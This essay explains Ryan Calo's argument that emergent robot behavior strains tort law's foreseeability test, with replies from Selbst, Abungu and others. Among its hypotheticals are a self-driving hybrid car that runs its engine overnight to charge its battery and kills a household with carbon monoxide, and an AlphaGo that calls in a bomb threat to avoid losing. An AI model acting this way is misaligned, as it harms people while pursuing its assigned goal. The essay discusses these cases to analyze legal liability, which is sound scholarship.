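# Ryan Calo on emergent robot behavior and the limits of tort law

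## What Calo's essay says about robots and law

Tort law is the branch of civil law under which an injured person can recover money from whoever is legally responsible for the injury. Its rules developed around human conduct and objects, such as barrels and bullets, that do not act on their own. Ryan Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) argued that robots fit these rules poorly, and that judges and lawmakers will have to make systematic changes to tort law and several other fields to accommodate them. Calo, then an assistant professor at the University of Washington School of Law, published the essay in the *California Law Review*. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, disputed parts of it in a published response, but according to the University of Washington he also called it "destined to be the starting point for much future research in the area".

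The "cyberlaw" in the essay's title is the field of law and scholarship that grew up around the Internet from the mid-1990s. When Calo announced a draft in a 2014 blog post, *Robotics and the New Cyberlaw*, he was partly interested in whether cyberlaw was still the right home for academics who study the next big technology. To answer that, he needed a way to distinguish one technology from another for legal purposes. He looks for a technology's "essential qualities", the features that set it apart from earlier technologies and from its own components, and then asks which assumptions in existing law those features upset.

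Calo uses the Internet as his example. He identifies its essential qualities as connection (anyone on the network can reach anyone else, cheaply and at any distance), collaboration (people share digital spaces and objects that they can change together) and control (whoever runs the software between users can watch and steer what they do). Connection upset the rules on jurisdiction. Under the US Constitution, a state's courts can hear a case against an outsider only if the outsider has deliberately taken advantage of the chance to conduct activities in that state. This test was workable when reaching customers elsewhere meant sending a salesman, but a website is open to every state at once. In *Zippo Manufacturing v. Zippo Dot Com*, a federal court in Pennsylvania had to decide whether a trademark owner could sue a California company there because Pennsylvanians could visit its website. The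 court held that an "interactive" site could support jurisdiction but a "passive" site, which only displayed information, could not. Some later courts followed this reasoning, and others struck different balances.

The question had rarely come up before because the law rested on the assumption that people who affect a distant place have usually gone there, owned something there or aimed at the people there. Calo also cites the legal scholar Mark Lemley's view that courts then adapted to the Internet with some agility. That is a reason for some caution when the same method leads to a forecast of upheaval from robots.

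That forecast starts from a modest premise about the technology. In the 1960s Herbert Simon, a pioneer of behavioral economics, called himself radical about what computers would do and conservative about how much they would change society. Calo was conservative about the technology and radical about its social effects. He expected robotics to advance mostly by solving known technical problems and cutting costs, and he saw little reason to expect AI to approximate human intelligence in the foreseeable future. He set conscious machines aside as a problem of a different order. For example, a machine that won both the right to reproduce, by copying itself, and the right to vote would overwhelm any democracy. In late 2026 his forecast about intelligence looks far too cautious, since AI systems now settle famous open problems in mathematics and finish software jobs that take skilled people a day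 or more, but his legal argument never depended on that forecast.

Calo's argument depends on a few terms from tort law. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was both the cause in fact of the harm (without it the harm would not have happened) and the proximate cause, and that there was real damage. Proximate cause limits a defendant's liability to some of the harms the defendant in fact caused. Courts set that limit largely by foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated the risk of harm. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness; American courts apply it, for example, to businesses that sell defective products. Calo points out that even strict liability requires foreseeability.

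### What counts as a robot

Calo defines robots as artificial objects or systems that sense, process and act upon the world, at least to some degree. The definition comes from roboticists' "sense-think-act" cycle and is mainly useful for what it excludes. A laptop with a camera senses and processes but does not act on its surroundings. A remote-control car with a camera senses and moves, but the person holding the controls does the processing. These abilities vary in degree. People on Earth largely steer the Mars rover, but it will not necessarily carry out an instruction that would take it over a cliff.

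The word "act" in the definition is hard to pin down because sounds and images also affect people, and flashing lights can trigger an epileptic fit. Calo's working answer is that a system acts when it changes its environment directly, and that supplying information in readable form is not enough. However, he imagines a room with a projected human figure that appears to walk about, responds to visitors and can order takeout on a line of credit, and he thinks it would be a rather arbitrary purism to deny that this system acts. A software agent that can place orders is similar to that system, so Calo's boundary between robots and other AI was never sharp.

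### Embodiment

Embodiment is a robot's capacity to act physically on the world under the direction of software, and so to injure people or damage property. Calo acknowledges that physical danger is not new to tort law. The earliest tort cases concerned the physical effects of objects, and judges settled long ago that a bullet can trespass on land where the shooter never set foot. He argues that a robot differs from a bullet because it is programmed. A minor change in the code can make two robots of the same design act very differently, the code may have many authors, and nobody can test all of it. A robot therefore combines software, which spreads easily and fails often, with the ability to cause bodily harm. Calo thinks robotics is "arguably" the first technology to do so, although in a footnote he accepts Lemley's observation that 3D printing and synthetic biology also combine the two.

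The combination matters because American courts have been lenient with software companies. When customers sued over computers that crashed or lost their data, courts applied the economic loss rule, under which a person who has suffered only financial loss generally cannot sue in tort and must rely on the contract. In *Transport Corporation of America v. IBM* (1994), a federal appeals court used the rule to deny damages for lost data, though data can be very valuable to its owner. Calo remarks that people are so used to this that hardly anyone would think of suing Microsoft if Word destroyed a manuscript.

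In 1996, Congress also limited the liability of online platforms through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. If a swindler uses Facebook to defraud someone, the victim can sue the swindler but cannot hold Facebook liable for what the swindler wrote.

Neither the economic loss rule nor Section 230 is much use to the maker of a robot that injures someone. The economic loss rule does not apply to physical harm, and courts have allowed tort suits where faulty software injured people. Congress passed Section 230 partly to protect free speech, because it did not want fear of lawsuits to make platforms police everything their users said. A company that invites outside developers to write apps for its household robot may resemble Facebook as a business, but if one of those apps swings the robot's arm into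 a child, there is no speech to protect. Calo thinks Congress would struggle to justify immunity in that case. He regrets this because he believes robotics needs open platforms as much as the Internet did.

This involves less legal change than it might seem. If the economic loss rule never covered bodily injury, a judge who refuses to apply it when a robot injures someone is following existing law. The industry's position does change, because firms that had two legal protections when they wrote software will be about as exposed to liability as carmakers once they ship robots.

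3D printing, which Calo treats as closely related to robotics, offers a better case for a real gap in the law. He draws on a 2013 essay by the legal scholar Nora Engstrom. A 3D printer builds a solid object from a pattern in a software file. Suppose that someone buys the design for a toothbrush, prints a copy at home and sells it to a neighbor, and the toothbrush cuts the neighbor's gums. Strict product liability applies only to people in the business of selling products, so the amateur who printed the toothbrush is liable only for negligence. The company that designed it is in business and has money, but courts have generally understood a "product" as something tangible. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the court did not regard the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia as a product, though the book was wrong about which mushrooms were poisonous. If courts treat a design file the same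 way, the neighbor has no strict liability claim against anybody and must prove negligence.

Calo says only that the same "may—or may not" turn out to be true of robot software generally. A manufacturer that sells the machine and its code together probably could not successfully argue that it had sold no product. The gap is most likely to arise where people buy a general-purpose robot from one company and download its software from another, which is the open market Calo hopes to see.

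### Emergence

Calo uses "emergence" to mean useful but unpredictable behavior that arises from simpler rules or from learning. He takes the term from the writer Steven Johnson. The stock example is the ant colony, where each ant follows a few simple rules and the colony as a whole accomplishes things that look intelligent. Most of the literature calls something like this "autonomy", but Calo avoids that word because it suggests that a robot decides how to act, and he sees little to gain from pretending that contemporary robots have anything like intent. In a 2011 book, Samir Chopra and Laurence White had recommended treating software as though it held intentions, whether or not it does. Calo objects that this fiction sometimes advances the law's goals and sometimes hinders them, and that Chopra and White give no theory for telling which it will do.

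Engineers want emergent behavior for practical reasons. Instead of writing code for every movement, a programmer can set a goal and train the system toward it, and the system keeps improving with practice. It may also find solutions that no person would have. Calo mentions a robot butler, from Carnegie Mellon and Intel, that appears to try one method after another for separating an Oreo cookie, and a program called the "Creativity Machine", from which Gillette reportedly got a patentable innovation in toothbrushes. In war, a machine that adapts could respond to enemy machines faster than any soldier.

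This makes emergence different from an ordinary malfunction, although Calo never compares the two. When a bug makes a robot arm jerk, the machine isn't doing what its makers wanted. An engineer can in principle find the fault, and an injured plaintiff can point to it. An emergent system that hurts someone may be working as intended, because its makers wanted it to find its own methods and it found a dangerous one. Calo gives the example of a robot that is told to clean or deliver a package and does so in an unexpected way that severely injures a bystander. Preventing such surprises would mean removing the robot's ability to find its own methods, which is what the owner paid for. This is why Calo expects emergence to strain the test of foreseeability.

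Calo's real examples are weaker than his hypothetical one. The comedian Stephen Colbert had a Twitter account that automatically inserted the names of Fox News personalities into film reviews, and one tweet implied that an anchor had taken communion while drunk. The artist Darius Kazemi wrote a bot that buys random items on Amazon. Both programs produce results that their makers did not choose, and it is fair to ask who should answer for a libel or an illegal purchase. But neither program learns anything. A random draw from a known stock of names or goods is unpredictable in a much weaker sense than a robot that works out on its own how to carry a package, and a court could reasonably hold that anyone who sets up such a draw has accepted everything in the stock. Calo himself considers the problem most acute in systems that are both emergent and fully embodied, but his essay contains no actual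 injury from one.

### Social valence

Social valence is the tendency of people to respond to robots as something between an object and a person. John Danaher, who summarized the draft in 2014 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), called it "social meaning" and found it a little more obscure than the other two qualities. The reaction is easy to provoke. Psychologists in the 1940s found that people attribute social roles even to simple moving shapes, and robots move among us, often with faces. Calo repeats an account of a soldier in Iraq who ran fifty meters under machine-gun fire to "rescue" a bomb-disposal robot.

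Someone hurt while rescuing a stranger can often recover damages from whoever created the danger, but someone hurt while rescuing a possession, or even a pet, cannot. Calo asks whether courts can maintain this distinction if people's attachment to robots proves deep and predictable. He also imagines the maker of a surgical robot negotiating over how the hospital describes the machine to patients. The maker wants the hospital to avoid giving it a name or gender, in the hope that a patient whose operation goes wrong will be less inclined to sue the manufacturer first. Calo suggests that we may be about to create a new category of legal subject, halfway between person and object, and that the law will have to accommodate it.

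A conclusion this large needs good psychological evidence. Calo mainly cites *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011), a conference poster by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues. It gathered "converging evidence" from several studies for the idea that personified robots may belong to a new basic category of being. The most important of those studies was published in full a year later as *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012). In it, 90 children, aged 9, 12 and 15, each spent about fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. The robot greeted the child, talked about a coral reef aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. A second experimenter then interrupted the game and said that Robovie had to go into the closet. The robot said that this was unfair and that it was scared of being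 in there, but the experimenter put it in the closet anyway. The researchers then interviewed each child for fifty minutes. They had been controlling Robovie remotely, although 81 percent of the children rejected the suggestion that somebody was doing so.

Of the children, 79 percent thought the robot, Robovie, was intelligent, 60 percent thought it had feelings, and 77 percent thought it could be their friend. Fifty-four percent thought it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98 percent for a person and none for a broom. But only 14 percent said a person could not own Robovie, and 11 percent said a person could not sell it.

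Calo paraphrases the research as showing that people tend to see personified robots as neither alive nor objects, that they attribute mental states to them, and that they find it difficult to do things to a robot, such as causing it discomfort, that would be easy with an object. The study supports the claim about mental states well, but the other claims less well. When interviewers asked whether Robovie was a living being, 48 percent of the children said no, 14 percent said yes and 38 percent would not commit to either answer, so the in-between view was common but not the majority view. The experimenter, not the children, mistreated the robot, so the experiment cannot show that the children would have found it difficult. The study included no adults, and the 15-year-olds were more skeptical than the younger children; only 37 percent of them objected to putting the robot in the closet. Kahn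 and colleagues describe their suggestion of a new kind of being as "highly speculative". Calo calls it a hypothesis, but he then says that the work has led increasingly to the view that no existing category fits.

Blame matters more to tort law than friendship does, and Calo's citation on blame is shakier. He reports that, in research from Stanford, people who performed a task through a robot shared more of the blame for failure and the praise for success with it the more humanlike it was. In the study, Victoria Groom and colleagues' *I Am My Robot* (2009), participants assembled either a humanoid robot or a car-shaped one, then played a game using that robot or one they believed someone else had assembled. The main result was that self-extension, the degree to which people take a thing into their sense of who they are, was greater for the car than for the humanoid, and greater for a robot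 the participant had assembled. An operator who feels that a humanoid is a separate party might well be readier to blame it, but that is an inference from the result, not a measurement of blame.

Calo's footnotes already included a better source, *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012), in which Kahn and another team measured blame. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), participants took part in a scavenger hunt with a $20 prize, and the robot Robovie scored the hunt wrongly and denied them the money. Some accused the robot of lying or cheating. In interviews, 65 percent held it accountable to some degree, less than they would have held a human being but more than a vending machine. This is the in-between response that Calo needed, though the loss was only $20.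 If jurors react the same way, an injured plaintiff could recover less, because a robot has no money to pay damages and any blame jurors assign to it may reduce the share they assign to its manufacturer.

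## How emergent behavior strains foreseeability in tort

Emergence, meaning useful behavior that nobody can predict in detail, threatens accident law more directly than embodiment or social valence does, because courts rely on foreseeability to decide who pays. Calo makes this argument in two separate parts of his essay and never lays it out step by step. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

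1. Courts limit liability for accidents to harms that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen.
2. Engineers build some robots to find their own ways of doing a task, so neither the maker nor the owner can predict everything these robots will do.
3. Some of this behavior will injure people or damage their property.
4. Some of those injuries will be ones that no possible defendant could have foreseen.
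5. Therefore, some injuries will have a victim but nobody whom a court can hold responsible.

Calo writes that truly emergent behavior "may herald a lesser or altered role for foreseeability", and that courts may need some other test if emergent systems prove deeply useful to society. Usefulness matters here because if these robots weren't worth having, a court could simply treat releasing one as careless.

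Step 4 is the weakest. Step 2 is about what a robot will do, while the legal test is about the risks a person should have anticipated, and a person can anticipate a risk without predicting the behavior that causes it. A parent who gives a toddler a hammer, for example, can predict that something will break without knowing what the child will hit. Courts generally require only that the general type of harm was foreseeable. Calo blurs this difference when he writes that foreseeability is absent where a system is "unpredictable by design". To support step 4, he needs a case in which the kind of harm, and not just the robot's behavior, surprises everyone.

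### Where foreseeability enters a tort case

Calo names five places where foreseeability matters, three of them in a footnote, but he doesn't explain how emergence would affect each one. The effects differ, and they don't all favor the defendant.

Foreseeability matters first to breach, the question of whether the defendant was careless. Judges often approach this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Skipping the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Suppose a force limiter for a household robot's arm costs $50 and would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 million injury. The expected loss is $100, so the maker should fit the limiter. If nobody has imagined the accident, the maker has no estimate of P and can argue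 that it had no reason to spend the $50. However, the maker can still estimate the chance that a learning robot will hurt someone somehow, and a force limiter guards against many kinds of accidents.

Emergence is a bigger obstacle to establishing proximate cause. A plaintiff who proves that the maker carelessly left out the force limiter can still lose if the robot caused a different, unforeseeable kind of harm.

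An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs, and that scope can depend on whether the employer could have "fairly foreseen" the conduct. If courts extended this rule to robots, emergence might not hurt the plaintiff much, since a robot that takes a bizarre route to deliver a package is still doing its job. The harder problem is that an employer's liability normally depends on a wrong by the employee, so courts would first have to decide whether a robot can commit one.

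Assumption of risk is a defense against claims by people who knowingly accepted a danger. Unpredictability helps the injured person here, because they can hardly have accepted a risk that even the manufacturer failed to anticipate.

Calo's last example is strict liability, which still requires the harm to be foreseeable. This matters because dropping the need to prove fault is an obvious response to accidents that seem to be nobody's fault. Casey (2019) adds in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that claims over a product's design require a showing of fault, even though lawyers call this liability "strict". Moving robot accidents from negligence to product liability would therefore not remove the problem.

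### Calo's cases

Calo's main hypothetical is a household robot that injures a bystander while doing its chore. Its owner bought a legal product and used it in an ordinary way, so it is hard to say what the owner did wrong. Calo wonders whether courts could hold the owner responsible the second time the robot hurts someone, as they do when a dog bites a second time. That would leave the first victim with nothing, and a robot that keeps learning might injure the next person in a different way. Calo concentrates on the owner, but the manufacturer is a more promising defendant. It chose to sell a machine that works out its own methods, and it could have tested the machine or restricted what it could do.

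In his second case, Calo imagines Darius Kazemi's random shopping bot buying Nazi memorabilia in France, where the sale would apparently be illegal. This raises a question about guilt, but it has little bearing on accident law because the purchase injures nobody.

Calo's most useful real examples involve programs that interact. In 2011 two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics book. As The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) explained, profnath's program set its price at 99.83 percent of bordeebook's, while bordeebook's program set its own at about 127 percent of profnath's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 percent. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 before someone at profnath noticed and, according to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, cut it to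 $106.23.

Neither program learned anything, and anyone who knew both rules could have easily calculated the result. But each seller knew only one rule, which supports Calo's suggestion that surprises are especially likely when several systems operate together. The surprise may still have been foreseeable in the legal sense, since a seller who lets a program copy a competitor's prices has an obvious reason to set a maximum.

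Calo's other example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which high-speed trading programs destabilized the stock market and, by his account, the Dow Jones index fell 10 percent within minutes. The stakes were much higher, but the losses were still financial. An investor who sued in tort would probably run into the economic loss rule before a court had to consider foreseeability. Neither example involves a physical injury that a court could not compensate because nobody foresaw it.

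### Exclusive control

Calo makes a separate argument about control, which concerns how plaintiffs prove negligence. Under res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer negligence from the kind of accident that occurred. The classic case is *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel fell out of a warehouse window and hit the plaintiff. Barrels don't normally fall out of windows if the people in the warehouse are careful, and the owner was better placed than the plaintiff to explain what had happened.

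Traditionally, the plaintiff must also show that the defendant had "exclusive control" of whatever caused the injury. Calo imagines several robotic systems helping to diagnose and treat a hospital patient, who comes to harm. The manufacturer and various programmers may each have some control, or perhaps nobody effectively controls a given system. If courts insist on exclusive control, the patient can't use the doctrine. Calo says courts would have to decide whether to take the requirement seriously in this setting.

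California's highest court faced a very similar problem in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), which Calo cites only to show that the doctrine survives in medicine. Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed under anesthetic, woke with a sharp pain near his right shoulder, and later developed paralysis and muscle wasting around it. The doctors and nurses he sued argued that he couldn't say which of them, or which instrument, had injured him. Chief Justice Gibson rejected this argument. He wrote that the test had become "one of right of control rather than actual control", and that everyone who had any control over the patient's body, or over the instruments that might have hurt him, could be called on to explain. At a second trial, the judge found against all the defendants, according to the later appeal opinion, *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949), excerpted by Apple Books.

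*Ybarra* suggests that dividing a hospital task among many parties need not defeat the plaintiff's claim. But Gibson limited the holding to unusual injuries that patients suffer while unconscious and under treatment, and he relied on each defendant having been responsible for the patient's care at some point. A programmer who wrote part of a robot's software years earlier never had that responsibility. Gibson also mentioned exploding soda bottles, for which a bottler could remain liable after the sale if the bottle's condition had not changed. A robot that learns on the job has changed since it left the factory, so its maker could argue that this reasoning doesn't apply.

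The exclusive control requirement has also weakened. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, one of the American Law Institute's influential summaries of American law that courts can choose to follow, does not include it. Section 17, as quoted in Twerski's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur* (2009), lets a jury infer negligence if accidents of that type usually result from carelessness by the class of people or companies to which the defendant belongs. Twerski, who had helped write the Restatement on product liability, hoped this would end the requirement for good.

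The New York State Unified Court System's *3.02 Res Ipsa Loquitor*, part of a guide to evidence, still lists exclusive control among the doctrine's requirements. The Illinois Courts require "control or management", either when the injury happened or when the negligence did, which makes it easier to apply the doctrine to a manufacturer that no longer has the product. Calo's hospital patient would therefore find it harder to rely on the doctrine in some states than in others.

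Calo doesn't discuss a more serious difficulty for plaintiffs. As Twerski explains, res ipsa loquitur depends on a generalization that negligence is the best explanation for a certain type of accident. We can generalize about falling barrels because we know why barrels usually fall. If a robot does something that no robot has done before, we may have no such experience to draw on. Twerski also thinks that a defendant should usually win if it produces hard evidence of another cause, such as a severe storm on the day of a plane crash. A manufacturer might try to use evidence of careful testing and an unprecedented learned behavior in the same way.

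Casey is more optimistic. He argues that investigators don't need to find a faulty line of code, because a robot's sensors record in detail what happened before an accident. Between 2014 and September 2018, California received reports of at least 120 accidents involving autonomous vehicles, and 86 of these vehicles were driving themselves at the time. Casey reports that investigators assigned fault in every case, usually to a human driver, although none of them formally applied res ipsa loquitur. He concedes that accidents between robots with no clear cause would raise difficult questions about fault and foreseeability, but he expects very few such accidents. His evidence is good for traffic collisions, where everyone already knows what careful driving looks like, but much weaker for a household robot that invents a new way to clean.

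### Risk management instead of foreseeability

If foreseeability no longer works as a test for liability, Calo expects "a broader role for risk mitigation within the law". He models this on environmental and financial regulation, which try to keep risk tolerable through default and liability rules. The law would shift its focus from whether a particular defendant should have foreseen an accident to how much danger a technology creates overall and how to contain it. Calo thinks this approach could become a routine part of the law.

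Calo doesn't say how much risk is tolerable, who would decide, or who would pay the person the robot injured. He also doesn't say what would limit liability once foreseeability no longer did. Without some limit, a company might have to pay for every remote consequence of selling a robot, a result that proximate cause exists to prevent.

In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) propose a more specific plan that also borrows from financial regulation. Guarantee schemes, funded at least partly by the AI industry, would compensate people whose lawsuits would probably fail because the harm was unforeseeable or because suing would be too expensive or complicated. Courts could then keep foreseeability as a limit on liability without leaving victims uncompensated. However, a fund that collects the same contribution from careful and careless companies gives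 neither much reason to improve.

Calo's proposal for criminal law is more concrete than his proposal for tort. He suggests making it a minor offense to put into use a technology physically capable of causing a specific harm, if that harm then happens. Prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty state of mind, much as plaintiffs would have less need to prove foreseeability under his tort proposal.

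### The 2018 version

Three years later, Calo defended a narrower claim. He told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that courts already knew how to resolve disputes over whether the driver, the software or the sensors were to blame for a crash. In *Is the law ready for driverless cars?*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, Calo (2018) wrote that American courts would adapt to driverless cars "just fine". Judges can hold a manufacturer liable when a product meant to move people safely crashes. He thought the truly baffling question was what to do about "genuinely unforeseeable categories of harm".

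Calo illustrates this problem with a hypothetical hybrid car. In a future where driverless cars are popular, one manufacturer sells a model with an excellent safety record that also learns to reduce its environmental impact. Its designers give it the goal of greater fuel efficiency and let it experiment with how its systems operate, as long as it follows the rules of the road and meets its passengers' expectations. A month or so after the cars go into use, one of them learns that it runs more efficiently overall if it starts the day with a fully charged battery. It runs its gas engine overnight in the garage to charge the battery, and the carbon monoxide kills everyone in the household. In court, the designers say they knew the car might crash, or run out of gas and strand a passenger, but never imagined it would poison anyone.

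Calo argues that the family's case could fail even under strict liability. A demolition company is liable if underground vibrations from its explosives make a nearby parking garage collapse, however careful it was. But in 1954 a Washington court refused to hold a company liable when vibrations from its blasting led mink on a nearby farm to eat their young. Calo considers the poisoned family's case closer to the mink case than to the garage collapse. He concludes that courts will have to reexamine foreseeability and "may wind up having to jettison" it, since the alternative is to accept victims without perpetrators.

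The hybrid car is a much better example than the ones in the 2015 essay, because it involves a physical injury and an unexpected kind of harm. Even so, the designers' defense isn't obviously a good one. They didn't foresee why the engine would be running, but it is common knowledge that a car engine running in a closed garage can kill people. A court could find that the company should have thought of this before it let software start the engine unattended.

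Calo also advises engineers to test adaptive systems in simulated environments, to let outside researchers probe them without fear of being sued, and to monitor them after sale. If these precautions become standard, a company that could have discovered the overnight charging in a simulation, but never ran one, will find it harder to persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen the deaths.

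## Whether negligence law can handle unforeseen machine behavior

The main reply to Calo is that negligence law requires only the general type of harm to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens. Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. In the standard illustration, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might have shot someone, not because it was heavy, so the hunter isn't liable for the broken toe. He would be liable if she had shot someone, even through a bizarre accident.

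Britain's House of Lords had reached a similar result decades earlier in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers left a manhole unattended during a tea break, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. As CaseMine's *Establishing Foreseeability in Negligence Liability* recounts, a boy and his uncle, also a child, played with the lamps and caused an explosion that severely burned the boy. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords reversed them because burns were an obvious danger of leaving the lamps within reach of children. Lord Pearce accepted that a defendant isn't liable for an accident of a different "type and kind" from anything foreseeable, but he thought it unfair to demand too much precision.

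*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes a similar test in American law, where juries ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. Courts have held that injuries from some very strange accidents were foreseeable. In one case, a collision sent a railroad engine around a circular track and into a passenger. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed. An unexpected chain of events can still defeat a claim, however.

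The result in Calo's hybrid car case therefore depends on how a court describes the harm. The family should win if the court describes it as poisoning by exhaust from an engine left running in a garage, but may lose if the court considers only the ordinary risks of driving.

Courts have no formula for deciding how broadly to describe the harm. If the description is "injury by a robot", every injury is foreseeable and the test no longer limits liability. If it includes every step the software took, almost nothing is foreseeable. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to stress the particular chain of events. He summarizes the work of two other legal scholars, Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, who prefer the broad description. Weil would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a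 surprise. Herbosch argues that a foreseeable category of harm is enough, and that negligence law needs targeted refinements for AI but not an overhaul.

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, considered the hybrid car example unrealistic because engineers program cars only to drive. He compared the car with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which astonished experts in 2016 with a move that no human player would have made. The move was unpredictable, but it was still a move in Go. AlphaGo would have been unpredictable in a different sense if it had called in a bomb threat to avoid losing. Selbst concluded that a single-purpose tool will normally cause the type of harm people expect from it.

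This reply was stronger in 2020 than it is now. Selbst wrote that every AI product then on sale had a limited purpose, but he acknowledged that the category of harm might become a problem if AI became more autonomous and gained more functions. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes agents that run continuously, remember earlier sessions and send messages for their users on several platforms. The types of harm such a system might cause are much harder to list than those a car might cause. However, Selbst also noted that this could help plaintiffs, because a court may treat more harms as foreseeable if developers know that a system could do almost anything.

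### How a firm can be careless about accidents it cannot predict

Even if the type of harm was foreseeable, the plaintiff must still prove that the defendant was careless. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland, whose argument Abungu also summarizes, say that developers cannot know which tests or safeguards would be enough if nobody can forecast all the ways an AI system might hurt people. But a company can estimate how often its machines will hurt someone, much as an insurer can estimate next year's house fires without knowing which houses will burn.

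Suppose a company has 100,000 household robots in use, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of seriously injuring someone through behavior nobody anticipated. The company should expect two such injuries a year, which at $3 million each would cost $6 million. A $2 million program of simulated tests would halve the risk and so save $3 million in a year. Under Learned Hand's formula, the company is negligent if it skips the tests, even though nobody could have described either accident in advance, because the tests cost less than the harm they would prevent.

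Even if the company runs the tests, it should still expect one serious injury a year, and that victim would recover nothing in negligence because the company took reasonable care. If a second round of tests at the same price halved the remaining risk, it would save only $1.5 million, so the formula would not require it. The victim would lose even in a court that described the type of harm as broadly as Weil and Herbosch recommend.

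If the company skips the tests, each victim still has to prove that its carelessness caused her own injury. A plaintiff normally has to show that this is more likely than not. Since the tests would have halved the risk, the chance that they would have prevented any particular injury is only 50 percent, which falls just short. She would need further evidence, perhaps from engineers who could recreate the behavior and show that the tests would have exposed it. Courts can also shift the burden of proof. Abungu cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which California's highest court did so after a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. A court could similarly require a company that never tested its robot to prove that testing would have made no difference.

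### Errors that a careful user cannot detect

Negligence law has always left some accident victims uncompensated because nobody was at fault. Selbst worries that AI could make such cases the norm rather than the exception. His argument concerns the people who use AI, particularly "decision-assistance" tools, which make a recommendation and leave a person to act on it. Doctors, financial advisers and data security staff use these tools because the tools find patterns that people miss.

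Suppose a tool suggests a rare diagnosis that the doctor had not considered. If she could reliably tell when it was wrong, she would need it less. When she can't, she has no principled basis for accepting one recommendation and rejecting another. A court can ask whether adopting the tool was reasonable, and it may well have been if the tool makes fewer mistakes than doctors do. But Selbst argues that the court can't then call her careless for missing an error that no human could have detected, because this would turn negligence into strict liability.

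Some errors are easier to detect if engineers build models whose reasoning people can inspect. Selbst describes a model that learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, which makes no medical sense. The pattern in the records was real, probably because asthma patients notice breathing problems early and hospitals treat them urgently. Researchers found the problem because they could see how the model used each fact about a patient. A doctor who saw the same thing and failed to overrule the model might be liable for malpractice. But if the model had linked pneumonia with skin cancer, doctors would not have known whether the link was a mistake or a new discovery.

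Selbst concedes that a misdiagnosis is exactly the kind of harm one would expect from a diagnostic tool and that the patient is an obvious potential victim, so he doesn't claim that these errors are unforeseeable in the usual legal sense. He argues that the doctor can't connect her decision in a particular case with the harm that follows, which makes the error unforeseeable to her for practical purposes. The rule that only the general type of harm must be foreseeable doesn't solve this problem, because a doctor who knows that a tool will sometimes be wrong still doesn't know when to ignore it.

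The argument is weaker against developers, who can test a tool on thousands of cases before they sell it. It may also weaken over time, because courts can expect more of users as they learn where a tool tends to fail. Selbst mentions a study at Duke University's hospitals, where staff who worked with an AI system for detecting sepsis gradually developed expertise about it. He doubts that users everywhere will learn quickly enough, because AI changes fast and companies keep so much about it secret.

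### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu attributes unpredictability to developers' choices rather than treating it as a fact of nature. Developers choose complex neural networks over simpler models that people can understand, usually because the complex ones are more accurate. They also choose to let a system find its own strategy. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices" because the developer decides which details to specify and which to leave out. He argues that a company should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability it built into its product.

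One objection is that the whole industry builds AI this way. Abungu answers that courts have often found an industry's customs careless. Another objection is that developers spend heavily on research to make their models understandable. He sees this as an attempt to fix a problem they created by putting performance first.

A harder objection is that developers of an unpredictable machine may often have no safer product to sell that does the same job. Simple decision trees can't do most of what people buy advanced AI to do, and Abungu acknowledges that the technology works as it does because of these design choices. The lack of an alternative is a good reason to make developers pay for the harm their products cause, because they also collect the profits. But it supports strict liability at least as much as it supports a looser test of foreseeability, and Abungu accepts that many of the usual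 arguments for strict liability apply here.

Calo's proposal is fairly modest and concerns duty, which a judge decides. If the judge finds that the defendant owed the plaintiff no duty of care, a jury never considers whether the defendant was careless. States differ in how they use foreseeability to decide duty. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider it. Oregon in effect presumes that a duty exists, while Iowa and Nebraska presume one but let judges reject it for strong policy reasons. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case.

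Abungu illustrates the difference with a hospital that uses an AI agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. In a state whose courts examine the particular facts, the developer could argue that the error came from an unexpected interaction between its software and the hospital's data, and the judge might end the case there. Abungu would have courts treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable when they decide whether a duty exists. The case would then go to a jury, and the developer could still argue that it had been careful or that the harm was too unusual.

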